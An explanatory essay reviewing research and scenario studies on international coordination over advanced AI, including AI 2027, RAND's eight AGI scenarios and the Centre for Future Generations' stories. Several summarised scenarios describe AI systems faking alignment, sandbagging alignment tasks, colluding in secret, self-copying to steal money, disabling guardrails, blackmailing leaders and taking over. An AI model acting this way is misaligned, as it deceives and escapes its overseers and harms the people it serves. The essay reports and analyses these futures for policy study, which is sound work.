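Many deals that would benefit everyone never happen because the parties can't find each other, agree on terms or enforce the result. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were easy enough, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately, without a regulator. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes that AI agents could make bargaining this easy. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity.

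In one of his examples, an agent acting for the parent of a child with asthma sets a price for diesel trucks to enter the street, and each truck's agent works out whether paying is cheaper than taking another route. In another, the agents of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition and name a single price for accepting a factory's extra pollution, a price none of them could have negotiated alone.

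States could use similar tools. A government often can't prove how strong its position is without revealing secrets that would weaken it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI delegates could examine both sides' secrets, announce only the agreed terms and forget the rest. This would help the two overconfident states above, because delegates that saw all the evidence would know that the states can't both have an 80 percent chance of winning. It might also reduce the danger described in *Racing to the Precipice*, that a leader will cut its precautions when it learns how close its rival is. The agreed terms would still reveal something about who was ahead, though.

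Easier bargaining doesn't make the result fair. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* notes that Coase's theorem doesn't address distribution, and that a party that starts with little will usually end with little. It also lists what efficient coalitions need, including technology that gives each party good reason to trust the others to keep their word. The residents and truck owners in Krier's example live under governments that can enforce a contract. He suggests automated escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until both sides do what they agreed to, but two superpowers can't easily hand their armies to a third party. He also concedes that people with political power can't credibly promise not to exploit it later.

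### Richer and weaker at the same time

States also care about how strong they are compared with their rivals. Scott Alexander, who contributed to *AI 2027*, gives an example in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, he writes, the American economy would be nine times the size of China's after ten years, and the United States could easily crush its rival. The example assumes that the two economies start at the same size. The ratio between them then grows by a quarter each year (2.5 / 2 = 1.25) and reaches 9.3 after ten years.

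By then, China's own economy would have grown 1,024-fold. China would have almost exactly the abundance in Drexler's second case and still have reason to fear for its survival. Fast growth makes this problem worse, because slow growth leaves plenty of time to respond. If one economy grows at 3 percent a year and another at 2, the ratio between them changes by only about 10 percent in a decade.

American policy suggests that such comparisons matter to governments. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Axios reporters who found in January 2025 that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials "came back to China." The article argues that technology leaders, investors and foundations helped shape this thinking. If so, the preference for staying ahead may be easier to change than it looks, though a government could also form it on its own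 by noticing that military power follows economic power.

Suppose a state cares only about its standing relative to its rival, and regards domination by that rival as no better than a catastrophe. With the risks in the invented example, it still prefers cooperation if it values parity more than a third as much as dominance. Such states can therefore agree on safety measures. But the prospect of extra wealth gives them no further reason to do so, because doubling both economies would leave their relative standing unchanged.

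Alexander's example comes from his discussion of Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends to the United States and China. Under the plan, the two countries would address unequal growth by agreeing on limits. They would confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all parties monitor, and let robot and compute production rise no more than fourfold each year, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan. These limits would still allow a great deal of abundance, since the plan projects that the economy would roughly double every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

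If both countries grew at the same capped rate, neither would pull ahead. Monitors would have to catch cheating quickly, because a country that secretly grew fivefold a year while its rival kept to fourfold would almost double its relative strength in three years. The two sides would also have to agree on where to start, since equal growth preserves any initial gap. According to the review of Plan A, this would probably be the hardest part of the negotiation. Equal limits per person would favour one country, limits based on existing numbers would favour the other, and there is no obvious compromise. The two sides would also disagree about what counts as a robot.

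Drexler answers that one side's wealth need not threaten the other if defence is strong enough. He thinks genuinely defensive systems are possible and would end the arms races that start when each side mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack. But he defers the detailed case, and some defences, such as an effective missile shield, could instead encourage a first strike. The objection about relative power is therefore weaker where limits on growth are in force or attack is difficult, but neither condition holds today.

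### Promises a winner could break

In the invented example, a state that accepts a third of the future trusts that it will receive that share. If a linear state expected to be the weaker party later, and saw only an even chance that the stronger one would keep its word, it would need a promise of two thirds. If the chance fell below one third, even a promise of everything would not be enough. The square-root state has the same limit, because diminishing returns make a small share more acceptable only if the state receives it.

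MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend reaching an agreement before it is clear who will develop superintelligence first. The United States and China could then each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it won. Once one of them has superintelligence, it has no selfish reason to offer these terms. The uncertainty that makes such a bargain possible may already be fading. Alexander argues that China would welcome an enforced tie partly because it is behind, and an American government might think it was giving up too much because it is ahead.

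Even if the parties sign early, the winner will still be tempted to break the agreement. The review of Plan A quotes a passage describing a classic cause of war, in which a rising state "cannot bind its future self," so a declining one may prefer to fight while it can. The passage suggests that powerful AI could enforce agreements. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly imagine "treaty bots," run by a third party, that would uphold an agreement even if both sides came to regret it. But the review points out that AI enforcement would be weak when the deal had to begin and would improve only later, so the parties would need to trust each other most at the start.

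It is also unclear who could make the promise. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A assumes a president could bind the United States for a decade. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

A more reliable approach is to prevent anyone from becoming strong enough to break the deal safely. Growth limits do this for the United States and China as long as they last, but they do much less for everyone else. Plan A offers other countries access to the AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls including them "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, since no other country could do much with AI by itself. Those countries would depend on the continuing goodwill of the United States and China. This is the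 strongest remaining objection for countries without leverage, because fixing their shares in advance gives them a claim but no way to enforce it.

### What growth can't buy

Some goods stay scarce however rich the world becomes. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, lists land, energy, human attention, legitimacy and positional goods among them. A positional good, such as high rank or the best house in a city, is valuable because others have less of it. Drexler replies that growth could preserve the ranking while improving everyone's life. In an example from his talk, billionaires build starships and the world's poor have orbital spacecraft. He admits that the desire for power over other people is a harder problem, because one person can have more power over others only if they have less.

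Territory can be just as hard to divide. Drexler predicts that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd to people who expected great abundance, though he acknowledges that the effects of competing for resources could outlast the competition. But states also fight over land for its history or its military position. More wealth might help buy off some claimants, but it can't create more of a particular place, such as a holy site.

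Actors with unlimited appetites can still agree to share. The linear state always wants more, but it accepts a third. Actors who place disproportionately little value on partial control are a greater obstacle, such as a movement that wants the whole world to follow its creed. If satisfaction rises with the square of the share, each side in the invented example demands 58 percent, so no deal is possible. Some ambitious people might still gain from sharing power. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that people with different private aims often share some larger ones, and that they can achieve more of these by funding them together. Someone whose aims exclude everyone else's would not benefit from this.

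Abundance can also harm people who have the power to block it. A country may gain enormously from an agreement while its leading companies lose. Plan A, for example, would require AI companies to publish their research, which would remove much of their advantage over competitors. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that entrenched interests might persuade governments to restrict growth, and that many of the people who would benefit from growth haven't been born yet and can't lobby for it. A much richer society could easily afford to compensate the losers, but companies would want to be paid before that wealth exists, because they would lose much of their bargaining power once they published their methods.

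## How do scenario studies divide up the possible futures?

Game models can show when rivals would accept a deal, but they leave out most of what would happen next. Scenario studies describe who builds the technology, how governments and companies react, and what life is like afterwards. A single story, such as *AI 2027*, follows one path in detail. A set of scenarios uses a handful of stories to cover the futures that matter, so its writers must choose which differences to represent with separate stories, and that choice affects how important coordination appears to be.

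### Crossing uncertainties and ruling out combinations

The simpler way to build a set of scenarios is to combine a few key uncertainties. An analyst picks factors that matter a great deal and could go either way, gives each an axis with two extremes, and writes one story for each combination. Two axes give four stories, as in Frase's scheme, which combines abundance or scarcity with equality or hierarchy. Such stories contrast sharply and are easy to remember, but the analyst has to make assumptions about everything that isn't on an axis.

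Adding axes soon produces more stories than anyone would read. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), uses six critical uncertainties. They concern capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. Six axes with two extremes each have 64 combinations, and GO-Science used research and expert judgement to settle on five stories. It deliberately left out policy interventions so that officials can test their own policies against each story. The set therefore doesn't show what a world with a treaty would look like, though it can show what a treaty would have to deal with.

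Morphological analysis can handle more factors. The analyst lists the parameters, lists the possible values of each, forms every combination, and strikes out those that contradict themselves. Suppose there are four parameters with three values each:

- Pace of AI progress: stalled, steady or accelerating
- Number of leading developers: one, a few or many
- Relations between the great powers: open rivalry, informal restraint or a verified treaty
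- Means of inspecting data centres: none, partial or reliable

These give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. A verified treaty is impossible without any means of inspection. Nine combinations contain that pair of values, one for each setting of the other two parameters, so ruling them out leaves 72. The analyst might also decide that a single developer can't stay in front once progress has stalled, because rivals would catch up. That rules out another nine combinations, but one of them was already excluded, so 64 remain. Checking for consistency can't reduce the list much further, so someone still has to use judgement to group the remaining combinations into a few stories.

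### Eight worlds after AGI

In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) crossed two axes to get eight scenarios. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. They chose scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood.

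The first axis is centralisation, meaning whether one actor leads AGI development or several race closely. High costs and export controls on chips favour a single leader, while cheaper methods and published models favour many developers. The second axis is who gains: the United States, its adversaries, neither, or nobody because development stops. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the two axes influence each other. Because the second axis is a list of results, they in effect worked back from each result to assumptions that could produce it. The eight scenarios therefore show how each result might come about but don't estimate how likely it is.

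"The New '90s" is the scenario in which one actor leads and the United States gains. American companies build AGI in an unusually close partnership with their government. AI favours attackers, for example by finding software vulnerabilities more easily than it fixes them, so the government takes direct control of development and decides not to spread the technology widely. Foreign developers reach AGI more than a year later and take years longer to put it to use. American AI speeds up research in materials, biology and manufacturing, which brings rapid growth and military strength. The US government decides who gets access and how to distribute the benefits.

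This future is orderly and rich without any agreement between rivals, but only if the AI is aligned, the government keeps its legitimacy, and other countries are too weak to challenge the leader. "Mushroom Cloud Computing" starts from similar conditions, with a growing American lead and China cut off from advanced chips. In that scenario, China fears permanent decline and may threaten military action against Taiwan, much as Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 when it felt economically strangled. The two scenarios differ mainly in whether the country that is behind accepts its position.

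In "Cold War 2", the United States and China both build AGI of about the same quality, and it remains so expensive that only large companies and states can afford it. Each tries and fails to deny the other chips and research. They compete to make other countries dependent on their own AI, and they fill the air and sea around Taiwan with autonomous weapons that could start a war by mistake. No war breaks out, but the rivalry leaves little room to cooperate on safety, and differing standards make serious accidents more likely. Pavel and colleagues suggest unofficial talks between experts, which have eased past rivalries. They classify this future as empowering America's adversaries, even though both countries gain, because the United States loses its former advantage.

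"The Corked Bottle" begins with an AI accident, such as a malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. Frightened governments sign a treaty that limits the development of AGI and lets inspectors monitor data centres. The United States and China both sign but cheat by continuing to fund powerful AI, though more slowly. Each watches the other for signs of cheating, such as a sudden scientific breakthrough or unexplained economic growth. Pavel and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma that is stable for now but always close to collapse. They classify it as a future in which development halts, which is misleading because the treaty only slows the two leading countries. The treaty does appear to keep AGI away from terrorists and other groups outside government control, partly because AGI stays hard to build.

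In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", laboratories in several countries, including China, develop AGI, but the United States and its allies adopt it faster and jointly restrict their rivals' access to chips. Attack and defence stay in balance, and the allies' advantage grows. Pavel and colleagues later cite this scenario to show that governance depends on trust between the major powers, but it doesn't support that claim, because the allies trust one another and shut out China and Russia.

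The remaining three scenarios are darker. In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is cheap, and criminals, companies and hostile states use it faster than governments can respond. In "Authoritarian Advantage", AI gives China's leaders near-perfect surveillance and truthful advice, while unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States. In "The AGI Coup", a few companies race, their AI systems coordinate with one another against human wishes, and people become too dependent on the systems to switch them off.

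None of Pavel and colleagues' eight final scenarios has the United States and China managing AGI together and both benefiting. They considered an outcome in which both countries gain relative to everyone else, but merged it into other categories because one side usually gains more. They also showed interviewees a draft scenario called "The New Renaissance", in which AGI develops under strict controls and brings a great age of science, but it isn't among the final eight.

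### Five stories with two endings each

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, used morphological analysis. It started with 25 parameters and kept nine that mattered for policy and were fairly independent of each other. Each is a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, and another is whether anyone knows how to align AI that humans can no longer check. The coordination parameter is whether there is a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful AI, with at least 20 members including the United States, the European Union (EU) and China.

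Nine yes-or-no parameters give 512 combinations. The Centre for Future Generations gives four examples of combinations it ruled out:

1. Alignment remains unsolved, but AI can't automate AI research. Misalignment would matter less with such limited systems.
2. The United States and China launch huge rival programmes, but AI can't automate AI research. AI would then probably not be a high enough security priority.
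3. One developer is at least a year ahead of all others, the American lead over China is under a year, and there is no treaty.
4. Powerful models are free to download, but nobody misuses them on a large scale.

These rules alone would leave 210 combinations. Each rule removes some combinations that are not contradictory. The third comes closest to removing only contradictions, but it also excludes a future like RAND's "Authoritarian Advantage", because a Chinese developer could be a year ahead of everyone while the American "lead" was below zero. The Centre considers the fourth combination plausible but left it out because stories about misuse are more useful for planning.

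The team grouped what remained into about ten stories, then revised them with comments from 20 experts, none of whom had direct ties to industry. The arms race story at first ended only in war, but some of the experts thought a long standoff was also possible, so the team added that as a second ending. The team did not assign probabilities to the stories.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contains the final set of scenarios. Its two key variables are whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or decentralised. The companies in the stories are fictional.

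In "Plateau", AI becomes useful, but developers run short of good training data. In 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, gambles on a training run five times larger than any public model's. In the better ending, "A bright winter", the run disappoints, investors leave, and society has time to adapt to the AI it already has. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. A rival called OmniAI soon publishes a similar model, outsiders remove its safeguards, and hackers use it to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments. The endings first diverge through technical luck. In the second, OmniAI then chooses to release a model it can't take back, and governments choose not to regulate such releases or prepare for attacks.

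"Big AI" is about a few dominant American companies. In the better ending, "The agent economy", the United States bans the release of the most powerful open models, and Europe responds by building its own computing centre and open models. When American companies threaten to leave the EU, only one goes, and customers can switch to European systems. In the worse ending, "Silicon blackmail", the American ban also applies abroad and makes it harder for Europe to build an alternative. The EU retaliates with fines and surprise audits, and the American companies, rumoured to have divided the world market among themselves, begin to withdraw services that Europe can't replace. The important choices are whether the United States extends its ban abroad and whether Europe develops an alternative before it needs one.

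"Diplomacy" starts with a frightening but limited accident. An AI told to make quick profits copies itself onto rented servers and steals about \$140,000 before anyone stops it. Governments fund joint safety research. Later, the United States and China agree to bar companies from releasing more capable models. Each country may still develop them internally, because neither trusts the other to stop. Both of the scenario's endings follow from this agreement.

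In "Licensed utopia", researchers learn to detect deception in AI systems, and within months they find a general way to prevent it. Dozens of countries then sign a treaty that licenses advanced AI, inspects developers, and taxes them at 25 percent. Member countries share the revenue according to population and need, and world growth reaches 7 percent a year. In "Unstable pause", new AI systems no longer reason in language that people can read. Outside researchers can't study the latest models because the agreement keeps them unreleased, and the United States is reluctant to share them even with a few trusted scientists. In 2031 FrontierAI's chief executive persuades the president to start a limited "pilot" that puts the models to work on research, and China does the same within days. Giving safety researchers more access and refusing to start the pilot might have led to the outcome in "Licensed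 utopia", but that outcome also depended on a scientific discovery that no agreement could guarantee.

In "Arms race", the United States and China run secret national programmes. China steals FrontierAI's models, and the two countries attack each other's power supplies. China falls behind and offers to pause military AI, linking the offer to its conduct towards Taiwan. The United States refuses because it cannot verify compliance. In "Hot war", China invades Taiwan, and automated systems retaliate within seconds, with almost no human review. In "Multipolar world", China blockades the island instead, which leaves time for an ultimatum, a nuclear threat and finally a bargain. Both countries pause some military AI, and auditors from the EU and neutral countries monitor their data centres.

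China's decision to blockade rather than invade and America's decision to make concessions separate these endings. Verification is still poor when the United States accepts the pause, so the main reason it changed its mind is the risk of nuclear war. This ending is still bleak, because governments can't tell ordinary use of AI from secret military training. They therefore restrict commercial AI too, and much of the wealth expected from AI never arrives.

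In "Take-off", the fastest scenario, AI improves itself until, by 2030, it runs entire organisations and people merely approve its recommendations. In "The cognitive revolution", the AI systems mostly act in people's interests. Growth reaches double digits and most countries introduce a basic income, though humans no longer really direct events. In "Loss of control", most of the systems were only pretending to be aligned. They have different goals, so they negotiate in secret, kill or blackmail human leaders, and build a joint successor to rule on behalf of all the systems. By 2196 only 220 million people are left, in comfortable enclaves.

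In both of those endings, the important decisions come in 2027, when people make the same mistakes. FrontierAI's executives dismiss researchers who suspect that its AI is faking good behaviour, and the government ignores a rival company's plea to slow down. No human choice after 2030 separates the two endings, so the better one is a matter of luck.

### A workshop on national security

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office held a workshop in March 2025 for about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, explains that the workshop's scenarios vary three things: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many leading developers there are and how close together they are.

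In "AI Stall", progress nearly stops and misuse is the main danger. In "Precarious Precipice", AI is advanced but short of AGI, and people gradually lose their role in decisions as they hand more of them to AI. The other three scenarios involve artificial superintelligence (ASI). In "Hypercompetition", two or more controllable systems create a risk of extremely fast, automated war. In "Hyperpower", a single controllable system creates a risk of global tyranny. In "Rogue ASI", an uncontrollable system threatens human survival.

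Cass-Beggs and da Mota propose international cooperation as a response to the scenarios, not as one of the three variables. Its aim differs in each of the superintelligence scenarios: to reduce the risk of war, to make sure a single system serves everyone, or to prevent the development of systems that nobody can control. Both were also among the 20 experts who commented on the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, as were a RAND researcher and *AI 2027*'s lead author. Similarities between these studies are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the groups had worked independently.

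### Where coordination enters

The table compares all three sets of scenarios. The studies don't classify their scenarios this way, so some placements are debatable. "Rivals" means competing states unless otherwise noted.

| Scenario | Degree of coordination | Who holds power | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues | | | |
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | High among allies, low with rivals | United States and allies | Order and abundance, mostly for the allies |
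| Cold War 2 | Low | United States and China | Tense peace with a high risk of war |
| The Wild Frontier | Very low | Many states, companies and other groups | Disorder as governments lose their grip |
| The Corked Bottle | Moderate, with cheating | United States and China | Fragile order, slower progress |
| The New '90s | Low | United States | Order and abundance on American terms |
| Authoritarian Advantage | Low | China | Stronger authoritarian rule |
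| The AGI Coup | Low among people, high among AI systems | A coalition of AI systems | Misaligned takeover |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | Very low | United States, with China falling behind | Threat of war |
| Centre for Future Generations | | | |
| A bright winter | Low to moderate | Widely spread | Order and modest gains |
| Decentralised mayhem | Low at first, moderate after attacks | Widely spread | Widespread cybercrime, then uneasy order |
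| The agent economy | Low | American companies, with European competitors | Order and uneven gains |
| Silicon blackmail | Low between states, possible collusion between companies | Five American companies | Growth for a few, partial power capture |
| Licensed utopia | High | Licensed companies under a treaty | Order and shared abundance |
| Unstable pause | Moderate, then weakening | United States and China | Return to racing |
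| Hot war | Very low | United States and China | War |
| Multipolar world | Moderate, under nuclear threat | United States, China and the EU | Fragile order, little abundance |
| The cognitive revolution | Low at first, higher later with AI's help | Mostly AI systems | Abundance with erosion |
| Loss of control | Low among people, high among AI systems | One AI system | Misaligned takeover |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | | | |
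| AI Stall | Left open | Left open | Growth with a risk of misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | Left open | Left open | Economic change with a risk of erosion |
| Hypercompetition | Left open | Two or more holders of superintelligence | Risk of war |
| Hyperpower | Left open | One holder of superintelligence | Risk of power capture |
| Rogue ASI | Left open | Uncontrolled AI | Misaligned takeover or extinction |

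Two studies treat coordination as an input. Pavel and colleagues assume close cooperation between allies in "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", and the Centre for Future Generations includes a treaty among its nine parameters. A scenario that assumes cooperation and then describes a good future can show how cooperation might lead to that future. In "Licensed utopia", for example, treaty members share the revenue from an AI tax. Such a scenario can't prove that cooperation causes the good outcome.

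More often, coordination is the result of a crisis. An accident leads to the agreements in "The Corked Bottle" and "Diplomacy", a wave of hacking leads the United States, the EU and China to pass matching laws in "Decentralised mayhem", and a nuclear standoff leads to the truce in "Multipolar world". In each case, the crisis frightens governments but leaves them able to respond. "Loss of control" also includes a warning, a narrowly contained bioterrorist attack, but it leads governments mainly to improve biosecurity, not to look for misaligned AI.

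Good or fairly good futures also occur with little coordination between rival powers. "The New '90s" requires a dominant country that others can't challenge, "A bright winter" requires progress to slow, and "The cognitive revolution" requires AI that happens to treat people well. "The agent economy" depends on competition, which lets customers switch providers. These scenarios are serious challenges to the claim that coordination decides the outcome, but only the last two allow both several powerful developers and continued progress, and in "The cognitive revolution" people lose most of their control.

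Bad futures without coordination are easier to find, and include "Hot war", "The Wild Frontier" and "The AGI Coup", where cautious companies lose ground to reckless ones. But coordination between the wrong parties can also do harm, as when companies divide up a market or AI systems plot against people.

None of these sets has two scenarios that differ only in how much people coordinate, which would be the fairest test of coordination's effect. The endings of "Arms race" come closest, but they differ in China's military action as well as in whether the two sides make a deal. The two endings of "Diplomacy" instead start from the same agreement, but one leads to shared abundance and the other leads back to a race.

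## What happens in the scenarios where coordination fails?

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) came closer to a fair test of coordination than the sets of scenarios did. Their story splits into two endings when a committee votes on whether to slow down. They wrote the race ending first, because it seemed most plausible to them, and then looked for a more hopeful ending from the same starting point. They recommend neither ending. They set the story in 2027 because it was the single most likely year in their forecasts, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

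### The road to the vote

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads the world, and DeepCent is its Chinese rival. In January 2027 OpenBrain has a secret model, Agent-2, that triples the pace of its research on algorithms. Outside the company, only a few dozen American officials know what Agent-2 can do, but Chinese spies inside the company also know, so the Chinese government is better informed than the American public. The president considers nationalising OpenBrain, but technology executives advise against it and he doesn't. In February, China steals Agent-2. The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

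By the autumn, OpenBrain depends on Agent-4 to do much of its research and run its cybersecurity. Agent-4's goals are to continue AI research and gain influence, and it has almost no concern for what people want. Researchers notice that it does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as though the noise were disrupting an effort to do those tasks badly. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover, but the probes also raise false alarms, so the evidence is circumstantial. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but the company's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind.

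In October someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, which India, Israel, Russia and China support. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. Those who want to continue regard a treaty with China as extreme and unlikely, although China has just called for a pause. They have some reason for doubt, since China is behind and would benefit from a pause, and its propaganda has been feeding the American backlash. Still, the story has no serious negotiation until December.

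The table lists the main decisions in each ending. Its entries for the race ending follow the summary that Eli Lifland, one of the authors, gave in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*.

| When | Who decides | Decision | What they know or believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race ending | | | |
| October 2027 | Oversight Committee | Keep racing | Agent-4 may be misaligned, but nobody has proof, and DeepCent is close behind |
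| After the vote | Agent-4 | Build successors that share its own goals | It knows that its goals differ from its makers' |
| From 2028 | American and Chinese governments | Hand more and more of the economy and the state to AI | A country that holds back will lose to one that doesn't |
| About 2028 | Both governments | Agree to install chips that run only a jointly designed AI | They think it will serve both countries, but it serves two misaligned AIs |
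| 2030 | The AI systems | Kill almost everyone with a bioweapon | They can now survive without people |
| Slowdown ending | | | |
| October 2027 | Oversight Committee, by six votes to four | Slow down and reassess | The same evidence as in the race ending |
| November 2027 | President and heads of AI companies | Concentrate American compute in OpenBrain | DeepCent is catching up |
| December 2027 | Both governments | Make no deal | Engineers think verification could work, but neither government is convinced |
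| January 2028 | Chinese leaders | Adopt a quick method of alignment | They suspect that their own model is misaligned but fear falling behind |
| February 2028 | President | Try to win outright | His AI adviser has warned that this could lead to nuclear war |
| April 2028 | OpenBrain | Go beyond superintelligence to still more capable designs | The safety tests look good, but AI systems wrote most of them |
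| July 2028 | Both governments | Accept a treaty that their AI systems negotiated | The White House knows the full terms, but China's leaders know only a cover story |

In *AI 2027*, the committee has the same evidence in both endings, so better information can't explain why one goes well. In that ending, the members vote to slow down because of public pressure and their own fear of misalignment, and two changed votes would have reversed the decision.

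The race ending also includes a deal between the United States and China, but it fails because the people who accept it can no longer check what their AI systems tell them. Lifland told AXRP that once everyone defers to misaligned AI, the outcome is overdetermined, and the bioweapon is just one way it could happen.

### How the slowdown ending buys time

After the vote, OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicated, so they have to write to each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who ask isolated copies of the model the same questions. The copies can't coordinate their answers and contradict one another, which gives the researchers enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it is much less capable. It can make AI research 20 times faster, compared with 70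 times for Agent-4.

By December OpenBrain has lost its lead because of this caution. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national security, to shut down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 percent to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's. Without this consolidation, OpenBrain's advantage would have been only two to one, assuming DeepCent had the same amount of compute. AI now does all the AI research in both countries, so compute matters more than brilliant researchers. By February OpenBrain is ahead again, and American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40 percent.

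The heads of the other companies agree not to resist in return for concessions, including a place in the project. Because the president can use a law against them, this bargain is closer to an order than to coordination between independent actors.

Agreement between states plays almost no part in this scenario. In December, American and Chinese diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. Devices that monitor what each chip is doing could probably verify a deal, but neither government wants to look weak, so they do nothing. In February, the president's AI adviser presents three options, including a compromise with China, and the president chooses to pursue victory. A treaty comes only in July 2028, three months after OpenBrain builds superintelligence, which is too late to give anyone more time for alignment.

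Even the treaty is mostly the work of AI systems. DeepCent's AI secretly admits to OpenBrain's AI that it is misaligned, and trades away China's interests for a share of the resources in space. The treaty averts a war, but in 2030 the AI systems help overthrow the Chinese government. Elections follow, and countries join a world government that the United States plainly controls, an outcome that for China's leaders is closer to conquest than agreement.

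The ending also relies on luck, because alignment turns out to take only a few months. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors tried for a while to write an ending that would go well even if alignment took much longer, but they couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. This is weak evidence that the world needs a long, agreed slowdown, or that it won't get one, because it reflects what a few writers found believable in 2024 and 2025.

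It is also uncertain whether people outside the government keep any power. In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee controls the most capable AI. By this point, the committee consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Members can read one another's exchanges with the AI, which makes plotting hard, and the committee gives both parties the same access to the AI in the 2028 election. This coordination within the state works for a while, but the committee could later use its AI to end democracy and could probably make its rule permanent. *AI 2027* treats this as plausible, along with a future in which the committee gives up its power.

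The two endings are therefore extinction and a concentration of power that may prove irreversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the authors' later plan warns of both loss of control and concentrated power. The plan calls instead for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, with development spread over perhaps a decade.

### When every danger arrives at once

In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, an essay from early 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research describes his median scenario for a catastrophe, in which no single decision matters much. He thinks AI development could also go very well.

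Hobbhahn assumes that developers can align transformative AI well enough to make it extremely useful, but don't know how to align superintelligence. In this scenario, getting from transformative AI to superintelligence takes between six months and three years. People still have influence during that time, but they are under great pressure. At least three companies are within six months of one another, and new methods leak between them within a few months, so no company has a secure lead that it could use to work on safety.

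Warning signs have little effect because they are routine. AI agents make mistakes, deceive their users and try to switch off their own guardrails. Some of these failures kill people. But each system does more good than harm, so people keep using it, and developers compare the accidents to those of self-driving cars. Hobbhahn thinks the developers are right about the early systems, but critics are worried about the more capable ones that follow.

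Governments have AI safety institutes with little money or authority. The armed forces help protect the companies' data centres but don't control them, and it is unclear who would take charge in an emergency. Most citizens dislike AI but have no powerful movement, and when politicians respond, it is mostly to job losses.

In these scenarios, five dangers become serious at about the same time, roughly when AI makes people ten times as productive in most jobs. They are a war between great powers, large-scale misuse such as an engineered pandemic, a company seizing power, a country seizing power, and misaligned AI taking over. Every company and government keeps racing and blames another for leaving it no choice. One of the dangers ends in an irreversible catastrophe, and Hobbhahn says it is very hard to predict which.

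If, for illustration, each of the five dangers independently had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 41 percent. An agreement that eliminated one danger would reduce this to 34 percent, while an agreement to go slower that halved each of the five probabilities would reduce it to 23 percent. If Hobbhahn is right about the situation, limits on the overall pace of development should help more than a treaty on any single danger.

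Hobbhahn admits that the essay is less useful as a guide to what to do. He would prefer a story in which he could identify the most important component and work on it. The essay's account is also hard to test, because almost any catastrophe in a tense period would fit it.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could gradually and permanently lose control of their institutions without any sudden leap in AI or any plot by AI systems. In their view, institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to look after even those who never vote. AI could end that dependence, which would also weaken people's deliberate steering.

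The economy is the simplest case. In the United States, workers' pay equals about 60 percent of national output and consumer spending about 70 percent, so the economy mostly consists of people producing things for other people. If AI does the work, workers lose their main income, and companies have less reason to make what people need. At first, people might live well on investments or state payments while making fewer and fewer economic decisions. Later, AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy, and people could struggle to afford necessities even as the economy boomed.

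Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruins its followers' communities tends to die out with them, which has limited how harmful ideologies can become. AI systems that write and recommend material could keep such an ideology alive without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early, mostly harmless example of machines helping to spread an idea. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed a volatile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and even models from other companies can now easily adopt the same personality.

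States depend on their citizens to pay taxes and to serve as officials and in the security forces. Governments funded by oil revenue tend to be less answerable to their citizens because they don't need to tax them, and the same could be true of a government funded by AI profits. Automating the security forces would end a government's dependence on people to serve in them, and AI surveillance could let it stop protests before they began.

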